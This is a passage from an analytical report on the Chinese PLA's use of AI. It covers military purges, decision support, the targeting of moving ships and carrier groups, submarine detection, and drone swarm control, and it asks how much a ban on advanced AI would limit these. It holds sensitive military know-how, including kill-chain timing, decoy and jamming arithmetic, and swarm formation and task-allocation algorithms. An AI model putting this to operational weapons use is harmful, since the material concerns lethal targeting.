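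That left the CMC with only Xi and one of the six members he had appointed in 2022, Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Zhang Youxia, one of the five who were gone, had fought in Vietnam, which gave him unusual authority, as UnHerd notes. In August 2026 Lim wrote that the post of joint staff chief was still empty and cited an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent holders.

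Specialists disagree about the damage from the purge. CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* expects it to harm readiness over the next few years but make the force more politically reliable. According to Lim's summary, Wuthnow (2026), in *The Danger in the Middle*, considers the disruption temporary and worries more about the late 2020s, when Xi will have better-qualified commanders who lack the standing to contradict him. On either account, the purge does the most harm to senior headquarters, where officers plan for several services at once.

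### Lim's count of PLA Daily

The official position is that AI cannot replace commanders. Lim measured how firmly *PLA Daily* holds to this position, using more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026. About 57,000 of them dealt with AI, command or party control, and Lim searched the full text of these for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. Lim counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human the final decision or the responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides".

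The newspaper has affirmed the commander's authority at a fairly steady rate as its coverage of AI has grown. The number of articles that do so rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, but the number that mention AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so the share went only from 4.7% to 6.1%. Articles about AI and command, the fairest comparison, roughly tripled, which accounts for most of the increase in articles affirming the commander's authority.

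Lim acknowledges the method's limits. Keyword counts measure how often *PLA Daily* uses a phrase, not how seriously an author means it. Nothing appears in the newspaper without authorization, so the counts reflect the institution's public position. They can't show what officers believe or how a headquarters uses its software.

Articles can also affirm human authority but mean quite different things by it. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) reported that one article from New Year's Eve 2024 favored having humans plan and AI execute. Decision support nearly reverses these roles, since the software drafts plans and a human approves one. *PLA Daily* has also given space to the air defense officers whose system would assign strikes by itself. Lim finds almost no support in the newspaper for replacing commanders, but a count of reassuring phrases would miss articles that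 would give the commander's work to AI without mentioning authority.

### Are the purge and AI one story?

Lim argues more broadly that the purges and the PLA's enthusiasm for AI come from the same problem: Xi has to control an army whose competence he doesn't fully trust. In Lim's account, Xi removes commanders he distrusts and hopes that machines will make up for the loss. The idea that machines might make up for it builds on CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an article in the magazine Foreign Affairs. It suggested that Chinese leaders may use decision support to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

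The purge may have increased the PLA's demand for AI, but it did not create it. Xi called for faster intelligentization in 2017, almost six years before the current purge began. The RFPs are from 2023 and 2024, before most of the CMC was removed, so they can't show a response to those removals. They also don't show why the PLA wants the software. Probasco and colleagues infer from other evidence that it wants the software because of its officers' weaknesses, but an army confident in its officers could issue the same RFPs.

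Lim's "distrust" also covers two different worries, since Xi may think an officer is incompetent or disloyal. Software that compares firing plans can help an incompetent officer but does nothing about a disloyal one. Xi's removal of Zhang Youxia suggests that competence was not his main concern. Jamestown Foundation's *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA* finds it plausible that the affair made Xi value loyalty above everything else, and it expects closer monitoring of commanders. A study by INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, considers four ways Xi might tighten control and judges the most likely to be a combination of younger generals, more political work and more monitoring. These measures address disloyalty, and none of them depends on battle-planning software.

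Lim sees a contradiction between an army that insists on experienced commanders and a leader who replaces them with software. This also seems overstated, because a person can have authority over a decision without the skill to make it unaided. A driver who follows a navigation system still steers and is still responsible for an accident, although he no longer needs to know the city. The PLA could likewise leave every decision to a commander, as its newspaper demands, while software supplies much of the judgment he lacks.

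The best part of Lim's argument holds whatever Xi's motives are. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to report that his unit is ready for war even if it isn't, and software that relies on such reports will give bad advice. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) had already warned that subordinates filter intelligence to suit the leadership.

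Suppose a brigade reports 20 working launchers but has only 12. If each launcher fires one missile, and each missile has a 10% chance of disabling an enemy ship, the software will show the commander an 88% chance of disabling the ship ($1 - 0.9^{20}$). The real chance is 72%. A more intelligent model given only the brigade's report would also show 88%.

The CMC knows about the false reports. Its disciplinary rules from the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". *PLA Daily* discussed the quality of data for AI in 77 articles in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. Yet Lim found no article saying that officers under political pressure may corrupt the data on which the software depends. Censorship could explain this, so officers may have noticed the problem, but they cannot debate a remedy in their main newspaper.

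The problem is smaller for software that works from sensors, as Lim acknowledges, because a satellite image isn't slanted to please anyone. Software might even make it harder to lie. If a regiment claims 100 hours of night training, a program can compare the claim with the regiment's fuel use and vehicle locations. PLA units in several regions already use AI to manage logistics records, according to Wang and colleagues, so some of the data for such checks should exist. Whether anyone would act on the results during a purge depends on politics.

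### What PLA authors worry about

The PLA's own researchers also complain first about data, though for technical reasons. In the articles that Wang and colleagues reviewed, these researchers write that there is too little real-world data and that existing data is badly integrated. Sensors perform poorly underwater, and few datasets describe that environment. Examples of complex air combat are also scarce. The PLA wants decision support because it has long been at peace, but for the same reason it has little combat experience on which to train the software.

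The researchers propose to record more from exercises, standardize measurements, adapt existing models with small samples and generate synthetic data in simulators. Each helps a little, but data from a scripted exercise reflect the script, and data from a simulator only what its designers believe about war. AlphaGo could improve by playing against itself because the rules of Go are completely known, whereas nobody has such rules for a battle over Taiwan.

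Researchers also worry about hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things fluently. Essayists in the PLA press warn of "information cocoons", in which a system keeps showing a commander what fits the patterns it has found, until he stops looking for other explanations. Some scholars fear errors that no human would make, because a staff officer may not think to check for them. An enemy can also cause errors with fake signals, maps and videos. Two writers conclude that AI may change the nature of the fog of war instead of lifting it.

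Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argues that officers must learn to ask the right questions and understand the software's limits, because a model cannot take responsibility for what follows. Understanding those limits is difficult. For example, a forecasting system might catch 90% of crises a week ahead and raise a false alarm in only 5% of quiet weeks. If one week in a hundred precedes a crisis, only about 15% of its alarms will be real. An officer who doesn't know this may put his forces on alert for nothing, and the other side may do the same.

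PLA writers have suggested a standard curriculum, a library of worked cases, and temporary postings to large civilian construction projects that use AI. The navy's newspaper has run a series explaining intelligentized warfare to sailors, which includes *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024). Researchers are working on software that adjusts its recommendations to the user's field and shows how uncertain each recommendation is.

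Western militaries face the same dangers. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, especially under stress. It advises commanders to decide in advance when and where their units may rely on such systems. That advice may be hard to follow in an army where one mistake ends a career, because a nervous officer is often safest accepting the system's recommendation, which he can blame if he fails.

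### How much a better model would help

Each of the five incapables calls for different help, and only part of it depends on the quality of the AI.

| Weakness | What software can do | AI required | What else the PLA needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a situation | Merge sensor data and reports into one picture | Narrow AI and existing language models | Honest reports |
| Understanding superiors' intent | Summarize orders and flag conflicts | Existing language models | Superiors who state a clear goal |
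| Making decisions | List options with their odds and costs | Optimization software; perhaps better general models for whole campaigns | Permission to choose, and to be wrong |
| Deploying forces | Schedule routes, fuel and loading | Optimization software | Realistic joint exercises |
| Dealing with the unexpected | Suggest responses that no plan foresaw | Probably better general models | Unscripted practice |

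Wang and colleagues similarly consider existing AI well suited to observing and sorting, but think that automating tactical decisions would take a "step change" in quality because models lack a robust understanding of how the world works. They were writing about the models of late 2025. General models have improved a great deal since, so the gap is probably smaller now, though it may not have closed. If it closes further, a frontier model could find campaign plans that no staff would think of, which would greatly help a military with few experienced planners. A ban on advanced AI would deny the PLA this possibility.

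In the near term, however, changing how the PLA commands would help it more than a better model would. A headquarters might need 15 minutes to gather reports, 60 to work out options, and 45 to get approval from the commissar and a higher command, for a total of 120 minutes. If existing software cuts the second step to 10 minutes, the total falls to 70. A far better model that cuts that step to one minute would reduce the total to 61. But if the headquarters keeps the existing software and lets the officer on the spot approve within 10 minutes, the total falls to 35.

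*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, argues that militaries have to change their doctrine, organization and training along with their software. The PLA will find this difficult, because delegating decisions means trusting an officer corps it has recently been purging. The Takshashila Institution's *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?* warns that PLA authors often treat AI as a substitute for experience, which may hide problems in training and joint operations.

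Most of the help the PLA could get from decision support in the next several years seems to depend on models that already exist, and on whether its officers learn to use them and feed them honest data. A ban would leave it with the same models and officers. The largest loss would be the chance of a much better model one day planning a campaign for commanders who have never fought in one.

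## AI in finding and striking targets

"Kill chain" is the military term for the steps involved in striking a target. American doctrine has six, as Probasco and colleagues explain: find the target, fix its location and identity, track it, select a weapon and a time, engage, and assess the result. PLA researchers also work on predicting what the target will do next.

PLA writers often discuss using AI in the kill chain. According to Wang and colleagues, *PLA Daily* published one or two articles a month on the subject between January 2024 and July 2025, and Major General Zeng Haiqing wrote of "instant kills". AI is most attractive for striking targets that move. A missile crew can store an airfield's coordinates years before a war, but it has to find a ship or mobile launcher during the battle and hit the target before it moves away. Jones and colleagues expect the PLA to struggle with this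 kind of strike, known as dynamic targeting.

### Finding, classifying and tracking

Suppose a radar satellite images 100 by 100 kilometers of ocean at one pixel per meter. The image has 10 billion pixels, and nearly all of them show water. A program can cut it into 10,000 tiles and run an image recognizer on each. At 10 billion operations per tile, this takes $10^{14}$ operations, or about a quarter of a second on one H100. A military can also find ships and air defense batteries by the radio signals they transmit. PLA researchers have published models that recognize jamming, and others that identify an enemy radar's mode, such as searching the sky or guiding a missile.

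Most of the targeting requests that Probasco and colleagues read concern finding, fixing and tracking targets. Some units wanted only to clean up a weak signal from a single sensor. The most ambitious wanted to merge results from drone cameras, thermal imagers and satellites, including civilian and foreign-owned ones.

Merging data from different sensors helps identify ships, since a large ship in a radar image may be a carrier or a tanker. If 300 merchant ships are in the area and a recognizer mistakes 2% of them for warships, it produces six false alarms. If a second sensor, such as a satellite that picks up radio signals, independently makes the same mistake 2% of the time, the expected number of ships that both mistake for warships is 0.12. Most merchant ships also broadcast their identity and position to avoid collisions. Many PLA requests were for models of normal traffic based on these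 broadcasts, which would make a large ship that broadcasts nothing stand out.

Tracking joins successive sightings of a target into one path. If two ships cross between images, the software has to use their size, speed and heading to work out which is which. Radar engineers have used statistical filters for this since the 1960s, and PLA researchers now apply deep learning to ship tracking and to drones that follow a target. In one request, the PLA asked for software that combines a target's path from videos taken at several angles.

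Small specialized models are enough for all of this. Good training data is harder to get than computing power, since a model that recognizes American warships must be trained on radar images of them in both rough and calm seas.

Predicting intent is a more mixed case. In 2022 four researchers at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University published a method for predicting what an enemy's unmanned systems will do next. A defender who can tell an attack drone from a decoy won't waste a missile on the decoy. A small model can learn the difference from speed, altitude and radio signals, but only if the enemy behaves as it did in the training data, and a clever enemy will avoid doing so. It is much harder to judge whether a carrier turning toward Taiwan is there to fight or only to warn. Nobody has thousands of labeled examples of that, so a better general model or a good intelligence officer might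 help.

### Order-dispatch targeting

The two air defense officers who borrowed from delivery and ride-hailing apps called their scheme an "order-dispatch" model. In a conventional strike plan, the staff assigns each target to a unit in advance. If that unit's launcher has broken down or is reloading, the staff has to find another. The officers propose "not predetermining strike platforms." As each target appears, the software would estimate the damage that every available weapon could do and assign the strike by itself.

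The gain comes from pooling launchers. Suppose five are in range and each is ready to fire 60% of the time. A target that depends on a single launcher has a 60% chance of a prompt strike, but if the software can pick any of the five, the chance that at least one is ready is $1 - 0.4^5$, or about 99%.

Assigning launchers to targets needs no advanced AI. An algorithm from the 1950s can find the best way to pair 100 launchers with 100 targets in about a million steps, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. The scheme depends more on data links to every launcher and on honest reports of which ones work. If jamming cuts off half of the launchers at random, each is available only 30% of the time, and the chance of a prompt strike falls to 83%, which is still better than under the fixed plan. But order-dispatch would also give the PLA the kind of key node that its own theorists look for in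 American forces. If the enemy destroyed the center that runs the software, no launcher would get an order, whereas a battery with a target assigned in advance could still fire.

The two officers serve in air defense, where the targets are aircraft and missiles that arrive within minutes. There is little to debate about whether to fire on a fast object heading for an air base, and warships have had automatic modes for such cases for decades. The same software would be more dangerous with long-range missiles, because a wrong entry on the target list could lead a missile to sink a neutral ship before anyone had checked the target.

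### Guidance and damage assessment

Near the end of its flight, a missile has to pick out the target with its own sensor. The computer that does this has to fit inside the missile and respond within a fraction of a second, so it can run only a small model. PLA journals have published work on planning a missile's path and on turning it while keeping the target in its sensor's view. PLA units have also asked for software that helps missiles tell targets from background clutter, and for laser equipment on drones, which could mark a target for a missile to follow.

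Only a few of the requests that Probasco and colleagues found concern damage assessment. One was for an "airborne damage assessment platform", and others for algorithms that measure structural damage in panoramic drone images. A small model can compare pictures from before and after a strike and find a collapsed bridge span. Damage to ships is harder to judge from pictures, because a burning carrier may still be able to launch aircraft and one that looks intact may have lost its radar.

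Poor damage assessment wastes missiles. Suppose a salvo of eight disables a ship 60% of the time. A force that can't see the result has to fire a second salvo every time to raise its chance of success to 84%, which takes 16 missiles. If it could see the result, it would fire again only after a failure and reach the same 84% with an average of about 11. If the PLA can't assess damage well, it will fire some of its large missile stock at targets it has already destroyed.

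### A carrier group 3,000 kilometers away

The American navy has been pulling its most valuable ships back from the Asian coast toward places like Guam, beyond the reach of most conventional missiles. *PLA scientists propose a plan to destroy US carrier groups* (Chen, 2026) reports that, in response, a team at the National University of Defense Technology published a step-by-step plan in May for destroying a carrier group with a swarm of anti-ship missiles from 3,000 kilometers away, about the distance from Shanghai to Guam. An open journal article does not prove what the PLA's missile force can do, but striking ships at that range is a useful example of where AI helps.

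China has plenty of sensors for the first step. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, current as of July 2026, counts more than 510 Chinese satellites capable of surveillance, with cameras, radar and radio receivers. *China poses a serious threat to American space dominance* (2026), a news agency's account of an October report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, says the number has tripled since 2018. Satellites in low orbit can image any place on Earth within 30 minutes. Those in geostationary orbit stay above the same part of the Earth and can watch it continuously, but they are about 36,000 kilometers up, so their images are coarse. If each pixel covers 50 meters, an aircraft carrier is fewer than seven pixels long.

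Suppose a low-orbit radar satellite has just taken an image with the carrier group in it. The times below are invented, but they show which steps software can shorten.

| Step | By hand | With existing software |
|---|---|---|
| Send the image to the ground and process it | 10 | 10 |
| Find and classify the ships | 30 | 2 |
| Check against other sensors | 15 | 3 |
| Choose launchers and plan the flight | 20 | 2 |
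| Get approval to fire | 15 | 15 |
| Ballistic missile flight | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 105 | 47 |

At 30 knots, a carrier covers about 0.93 kilometers a minute. After $t$ minutes it can be anywhere in a circle with an area of

$$A = \pi\,(0.93\,t)^2$$

After 105 minutes the circle has a radius of 97 kilometers and an area of about 30,000 square kilometers. After 47 minutes the radius is 44 kilometers and the area is about 6,000 square kilometers. Software has cut the area by four fifths, but the smaller circle is probably still too large for a missile that has less than a minute to search it on its way down.

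The missile therefore needs an update on the carrier's position during flight. If a satellite or drone finds the carrier again and sends its position five minutes before impact, the circle shrinks to about 70 square kilometers. That one update helps more than all the time saved in the table. It requires a sensor overhead and a working link to the missile at that moment, and better AI provides neither. The software matters even less for slower weapons, because a subsonic cruise missile would take more than three hours to fly the distance.

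American forces can break the chain by jamming the radar satellite or the link to the missile, or by using decoys. Suppose 24 missiles arrive and each has a 10% chance of getting through the defenses and disabling the carrier. If all of them head for the carrier, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. If three convincing decoys each draw as many missiles as the carrier does, only six head for the carrier and the chance falls to 47%. Checking one sensor against another doesn't help much when a decoy both reflects radar and transmits like a carrier, because both sensors then give the same wrong result.

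Losing communications links can stop a force even when its weapons work. Ukrainian forces immediately became less able to target the Russians when the United States restricted their access to Starshield, a satellite service, according to *China poses a serious threat to American space dominance*. The PLA has prepared for such losses, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China’s Evolving Counter Intervention Capabilities* (2024) describes the PLA's command and sensor network as redundant and resilient. By the U.S. Space Force's count, China had also launched 368 satellites for two new low-orbit communications networks by June 2026, which should give it more ways to relay messages. Yet PLA researchers still publish a great deal on bandwidth, delays and interference, which leads Wang and colleagues to conclude that the PLA hasn't solved its communications problem. PLA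 units have also asked for algorithms to counter jamming.

The table leaves out the wait for a satellite image, which may get shorter. *DIA's Challenges to Security in Space 2026* (Karabashian, 2026) reports that a Chinese state company plans to have 300 satellites in very low orbit by 2030, which could respond to a request within 10 to 15 minutes. Karabashian writes for a company that wants to build an American equivalent, so it has a commercial interest in the warning. But if the plan succeeds, the satellites will improve the PLA's kill chain whether or not advanced AI is banned.

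### Submarines and satellites

Many of the PLA's requests address American strengths, perhaps the greatest of which is the submarine force. American submarines could play a large part in a war over Taiwan, and the PLA has trouble hearing them. Probasco and colleagues found many requests for help with this, including software that recognizes submarines from sonar data, improves torpedo homing, and builds three-dimensional images of small objects underwater.

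Other PLA requests were for models that map the ocean's salinity, predict temperatures at depth and learn its normal background noise. These conditions affect the search for submarines because sound bends as it passes between layers of water of different temperature and salinity, so a submarine can be inaudible to a sensor that is quite close. PLA units also planned a "global underwater marine environment dynamic analysis system" that would use satellite measurements of the height and temperature of the sea surface. Such data also helps fishermen and weather forecasters, so some of the requests may not be about submarines.

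AI could only partly make up for quieter submarines. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its strength falls with the square of the distance. A submarine that emits a tenth as much sound is therefore audible at about a third of the distance, and a network needs ten times as many sensors to cover the same area. Software that can recognize a signal half as strong doubles the area each sensor covers, but that is still only a fifth of the area it could cover against the louder submarine. A more intelligent general model couldn't recover a sound that never reached the sensor. The model for recognizing these signals can be small, but it needs recordings of American submarines, which are scarce because those submarines are so hard to hear.

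The PLA is therefore also adding sensors. Erickson's *Statement for the Record* (2026), written for the commission that advises Congress, describes a network of seabed sensors, unmanned underwater systems, surveillance ships and patrol aircraft, as well as rapid growth in China's stock of underwater drones. Erickson notes that Chinese submarines still focus mainly on surface ships but expects them to get better at hunting other submarines over the next several years. Jones and colleagues, who call undersea warfare the Chinese navy's "Achilles' heel", agree that the navy is working on the problem. The Star's *Why submarine attacks may prove to be the Achilles’ heel* (2026) reports a similar finding from August, that the navy still lags behind the United States in undersea warfare and that this could leave its new carriers vulnerable.

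American forces also rely heavily on satellites, and the PLA wants to track those too. Its units asked for programs that determine a satellite's orbit, detect unusual movements, work out which way the satellite is facing and predict what equipment it carries. The requests are short, and Probasco and colleagues often couldn't tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that a sensor detects. Much of the work needs little AI, because physics accurately predicts the path of a satellite that isn't firing its engines. A small model could help detect when one has changed course.

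Once the PLA has located a satellite, it has several ways to attack it. The Space Force lists an operational missile against satellites in low orbit, ground-based lasers that can disrupt or damage sensors, and jammers that the PLA regularly uses in exercises. But a PLA that tracks carriers from orbit also has valuable satellites of its own to lose, and debris from missile strikes would threaten them along with everyone else's.

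### How much of this works

Observers interviewed by Jones and colleagues said the PLA's air force is far better at hitting stationary targets than mobile ones, Ma reports. American officials, however, can sound as if the PLA could already find and hit moving ships. A statement quoted in TWZ's *China's growing armada of spy satellites* describes more than 500 Chinese satellites, networked to track carriers, destroyers and aircraft around the Pacific and to cue long-range weapons.

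Both assessments can be right. Satellites are easy to count, but they cover only the beginning of the chain. The interviews cover the whole chain, but mostly reflect what foreign officers have seen in peacetime, and what they say about pilots may not apply to the missile crews who would fire at a carrier. Both sources are also biased, since the Space Force's budget depends on the threat from orbit and Jones and colleagues went looking for weaknesses. On balance, the PLA can probably find a carrier group in the western Pacific much of the time. It is far less certain whether the PLA can keep tracking the group through jamming and decoys until a missile arrives, and the PLA itself may not know.

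AI has not visibly closed the gap. Wang and colleagues found no concrete case of the Chinese military using AI to speed up decisions. Censorship may partly explain this, since Chinese media rarely cover weapons in as much depth as logistics. But the interviews with foreign officers support the finding, which makes it more convincing than the lack of media reports alone would.

There is one sign of wartime use, though not by the PLA itself. *China & Taiwan Update, September 18, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reports that Chinese companies with likely links to the PLA sold analysis of geographic intelligence to Iran. Selling such analysis is much easier than guiding a missile to a moving ship, but the companies may learn from it what a military at war needs.

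### Which steps need better AI

Wang and colleagues think existing AI is good enough for observing and sorting, but that automating tactical decisions would take a "step change", except in clear cases, which existing systems can handle well enough. In their view, the models of late 2025 lacked a robust world model, meaning an internal grasp of physics, cause and effect, and the moral and social risks of an action.

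General models have become much more capable since then, and Chinese researchers have begun to use language models in targeting. *China touts AI 'brain' to speed up satellite targeting* (Kong, 2026) describes the Air Target Agent System, which a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences unveiled in April. Without human help, language models divide a request into smaller tasks, choose an algorithm for each, coordinate the work and try to recover when something fails. Until recently, an analyst had to do this. The system still relies on specialized algorithms to process the images, and it interprets what a satellite has detected, which is the kind of task Wang and colleagues consider easier. Its developers have not yet explored larger deployments in real conditions.

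Kong also mentions reports that the United States is using large models in its war with Iran for every stage of targeting, up to the final selection of strikes. If the reports are accurate, automation has reached the decision steps sooner than Wang and colleagues expected. But the details are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the models decide rather than recommend.

The need for a "step change" now looks overstated for routine choices, such as which battery should fire at a ship that several sensors have identified, but it still seems about right when the enemy is trying to deceive. Suppose a carrier transmits loudly while all its escorts keep silent. A recognizer matches the signals and reports a carrier. An experienced officer would wonder why it is transmitting so loudly and might hold his missiles back. A much better general model might also flag a possible deception and look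 for evidence to test it, in seconds and for every contact at once.

A ban on advanced AI would deny the PLA that kind of judgment, but the PLA would keep the recognition, tracking and dispatch software that handles most of the work of finding and striking targets. American decoys would also be more effective than they would be against a PLA with better models.

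## Unmanned systems, swarms and logistics

The PLA wants unmanned vehicles to take over much of the fighting that people now do from ships, tanks and cockpits. According to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PLA Concepts of UAV Swarms and Manned/Unmanned Teaming*, the PLA hopes to go from using unmanned systems to support a human force to centering the force on them. Chai Shan, a military author, predicted in the PLA's newspaper that AI would run groups of unmanned aircraft and that crewed fighters would rely on drone formations for extra sensors and weapons (The Washington Times, 2026). How much of this a ban on advanced AI would prevent depends on how many of these vehicles already work and how much intelligence each one needs.

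### From the Beijing parade to the Zhuhai airshow

At a military parade in Beijing on September 3, 2025, China showed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly beside crewed jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Before the parade, the State Council Information Office said all the equipment came from "currently active main battle systems", Janes reported.

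That claim deserves some doubt for the newest drones. A few months earlier, The Washington Times (2025) quoted the institute's study, which had found no public evidence that any prototype for swarms, or for teaming with crewed aircraft, was fully operational in a regular PLA unit. In December 2026, one of the parade's drones was on display at the Zhuhai airshow, China's largest arms exhibition, still without a public designation. *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention* (Liang, 2026) describes Chinese experts trying to work out its role from its shape. A second stealth drone there was entirely new, and one expert thought it might be a wingman, a scout or just a practice target for other aircraft.

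The evidence is better for large drones that people fly remotely. In August 2026, state television showed the air force using the GJ-3A, WZ-10 and WZ-7 together to collect intelligence for the army, navy and missile force, as Liang (2026) reported in *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut*.

Of the stealth combat drones, the GJ-11 seems to be the furthest along in development. A commentator in Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (2026) estimated that the tailless aircraft weighs more than 10 tons at takeoff. The air force showed one flying in formation with a J-20 fighter in November 2025, according to Army Recognition's *China showcases GJ-11 Dark Dragon at UMEX 2026* (2026). A year later, Beijing publicized the drone's first live-fire strike and its teaming with J-16 and J-20 fighters, according to Newdick's *China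 Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (2026). Two human operators carried out that strike and hit with the first round, according to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026). The test is good evidence that the aircraft and its weapon work, but not that the GJ-11 can fight by itself.

The CH-7, another stealth drone, first flew in December 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, quotes an engineer who says it can fly for 16 hours, slip into defended airspace and designate targets for long-range strikes. If so, it could supply the mid-flight update that a missile needs to hit a moving carrier. Its manufacturer also sells the CH-9, a five-ton armed drone with a claimed endurance of 40 hours.

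The "Killer Whale" is an unmanned warship 190 feet long. SAN's *China unveils new stealth jet and 'space-air fighter'* cites Chinese media as saying it has a range of around 4,000 nautical miles. The parade included two very large underwater drones, the AJX002 and HSU100. China.com listed packs of "robot wolves" among the exhibits for Zhuhai in 2026.

| System | Type | Best public evidence | Status |
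|---|---|---|---|
| GJ-3A, WZ-10, WZ-7 | Reconnaissance drones; the GJ-3A also carries weapons | Air force footage, August 2026 | In service |
| GJ-11 | Stealth attack drone | Live-fire strike, flights with fighters | Tested, probably in service |
| CH-7 | Stealth reconnaissance drone | First flight in December 2025, later tests | Tested |
| CH-9 | Armed drone for export | Full-size aircraft for Zhuhai, 2026 | Displayed |
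| Wingman and air-superiority drones | Combat aircraft, some to fly beside crewed jets | Beijing parade, 2025 | Displayed, officially in service |
| Killer Whale | Unmanned warship | Zhuhai, 2024 | Displayed |
| AJX002, HSU100 | Underwater drones | Beijing parade, 2025 | Displayed, officially in service |
| Robot wolves | Ground robots | Zhuhai, 2026 | Displayed |

Some of these may never join the PLA in large numbers. Zhuhai is a trade fair attended partly by foreign customers, and a drone shown there may not have a buyer yet. One such product is the WL-X, an aircraft for attacking ships and submarines. *Singapore Airshow 2026* (Rahmat, 2026) reports that it was shown as a model.

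### How a swarm works

In a swarm, many unmanned vehicles coordinate with one another under few human operators. Since at least 2020, the PLA has discussed how a single command node could coordinate dozens of drones. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington, reports that in 2021 the PLA identified swarms as a field where it might surpass the United States, even though American drones were better overall. PLA journals have since published many papers on the individual problems involved in building swarms, which Wang and colleagues list.

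One is formation control. Each drone needs to keep its place without a pilot and without a central computer that steers everyone. A common rule sets the velocity $u_i$ of drone $i$ from the positions of its neighbors:

$$u_i = -k \sum_{j} \left[(x_i - x_j) - (d_i - d_j)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the drone's actual position, $d_i$ is its place in the planned formation, and $k$ is a constant that sets how quickly it corrects its position. Suppose two drones should be 20 meters apart but have drifted to 26. With $k$ at 0.5 per second, each moves toward the other at 3 meters per second and slows as the distance approaches 20 meters. The same rule works for two hundred drones, and each needs only a few dozen arithmetic operations to apply it.

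Path planning software finds a route by dividing the map into cells, giving each a penalty score and searching for the route with the lowest total. Suppose a safe cell scores one point and a cell within range of an air defense battery scores five. A direct route across ten cells, four of them within range, totals 26 points, while a detour across 16 safe cells totals 16, so the drone takes the detour even though it is longer. In a swarm, the software also has to keep two drones out of the same cell at the same moment.

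In task allocation, the obvious choice for each drone can be bad for the group. Suppose drone A could reach an enemy radar in two minutes and a launcher in three, while drone B would need three minutes for the radar and seven for the launcher. If A takes the nearest target, B doesn't reach the launcher for seven minutes. If A takes the launcher instead, the drones reach both targets within three. One method for finding such solutions works like an auction. When both drones bid for the radar, its "price" rises until the drone that loses less time by switching, in this case A, takes the launcher. The drones can run the auction among themselves, and if the enemy shoots one down, the others can bid for its target.

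Drones in a swarm have to communicate, and radio capacity is limited. A swarm of 200 would need 19,900 links to connect every drone to every other, but only 600 if each exchanges data with six neighbors. PLA researchers also study "event-triggered" control, in which a drone transmits only when it has strayed noticeably from its neighbors' estimate of its position. If 200 drones each report their position ten times a second, they send 2,000 messages a second. If each drone needs to correct its neighbors' estimate only every two seconds, the total falls to 100 messages a second.

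### When the links fail

Jamming disrupts a swarm's long links more easily than its short ones because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the operator is 50 kilometers from the swarm and an enemy jammer is 10 kilometers away, the jammer can match the operator's signal with one twenty-fifth of the operator's power, assuming similar antennas. To match the signal one drone receives from another 100 meters away, the jammer would need 10,000 times the transmitting drone's power. Moderate jamming is therefore likely to cut off the operator while leaving the drones linked to each other.

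Engineers have to decide in advance what the drones do when they lose their link. They can program the drones to fly home, circle until the link returns, finish the tasks they already have, or choose new targets themselves. Choosing new targets keeps the swarm most useful in a jammed battle, but it is also the most likely to kill the wrong people, since nobody can call the drones back.

If the jamming is strong enough to break the links between drones as well, each drone must act alone. Ten drones that each choose at random among ten targets will cover only about 6.5 of them on average, because some pick the same one. They are still dangerous, but they lose most of the advantage of being a swarm. Satellite navigation may fail too, and a drone would then have to find its way by comparing camera images with a stored map.

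Wang and colleagues suggest that better autonomy could ease the PLA's communications problem by reducing the need for a constant flow of data.

### One operator and two hundred drones

China's best-known claim about drone swarms dates from January 2026, when state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology were testing their algorithms on real drones, and that a single operator could control more than 200. The drones could fly in precise formations and divide up tasks, such as scouting several targets at once.

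Chinese entertainment companies have flown more than 10,000 drones at once in light shows, so flying 200 isn't very impressive by itself. Each drone in those shows follows a path that a computer prepared beforehand. Dividing up tasks in flight is harder and would be real progress, but a demonstration is weak evidence of how a swarm would do against jamming and gunfire. The operator also doesn't direct each drone individually. Spending ten seconds on each of 200 drones would take 33 minutes, so in practice the operator sets goals for the group and the software does the rest.

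The RFP for controlling more than 80 airborne assets over 200 miles covers fewer aircraft but is probably harder to meet. Because the Earth curves, an aircraft 200 miles from a ground antenna has to fly at about 6,000 meters to stay in its line of sight. Anything lower needs a relay, such as a satellite or another aircraft, and the enemy can attack the relay.

A state-owned company says it can now command unmanned vehicles over longer distances. Its Hongshan system can connect drones, ground vehicles and boats from different manufacturers, and the company planned to send commands from Zhuhai to a base in Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 kilometers away, during Airshow China 2026. The military commentator Song Zhongping says the drones at the far end must make some decisions themselves to compensate for satellite delays (Liang, 2026, *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to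 debut at Airshow China 2026*). A signal sent through a geostationary satellite takes about a quarter of a second each way, which is too long for avoiding a collision but hardly matters for an order to search a valley.

Wang and colleagues conclude that swarms are still under active development and not yet mature. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, quoted by FlightGlobal, nonetheless judges them closer to use than drones that fight beside crewed jets. In the PLA's concept for such teams, according to Japan's defense research institute, NIDS, the officer in the rear seat of a J-20S fighter would control several drones in real time, with AI helping to process the information.

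### What runs on board

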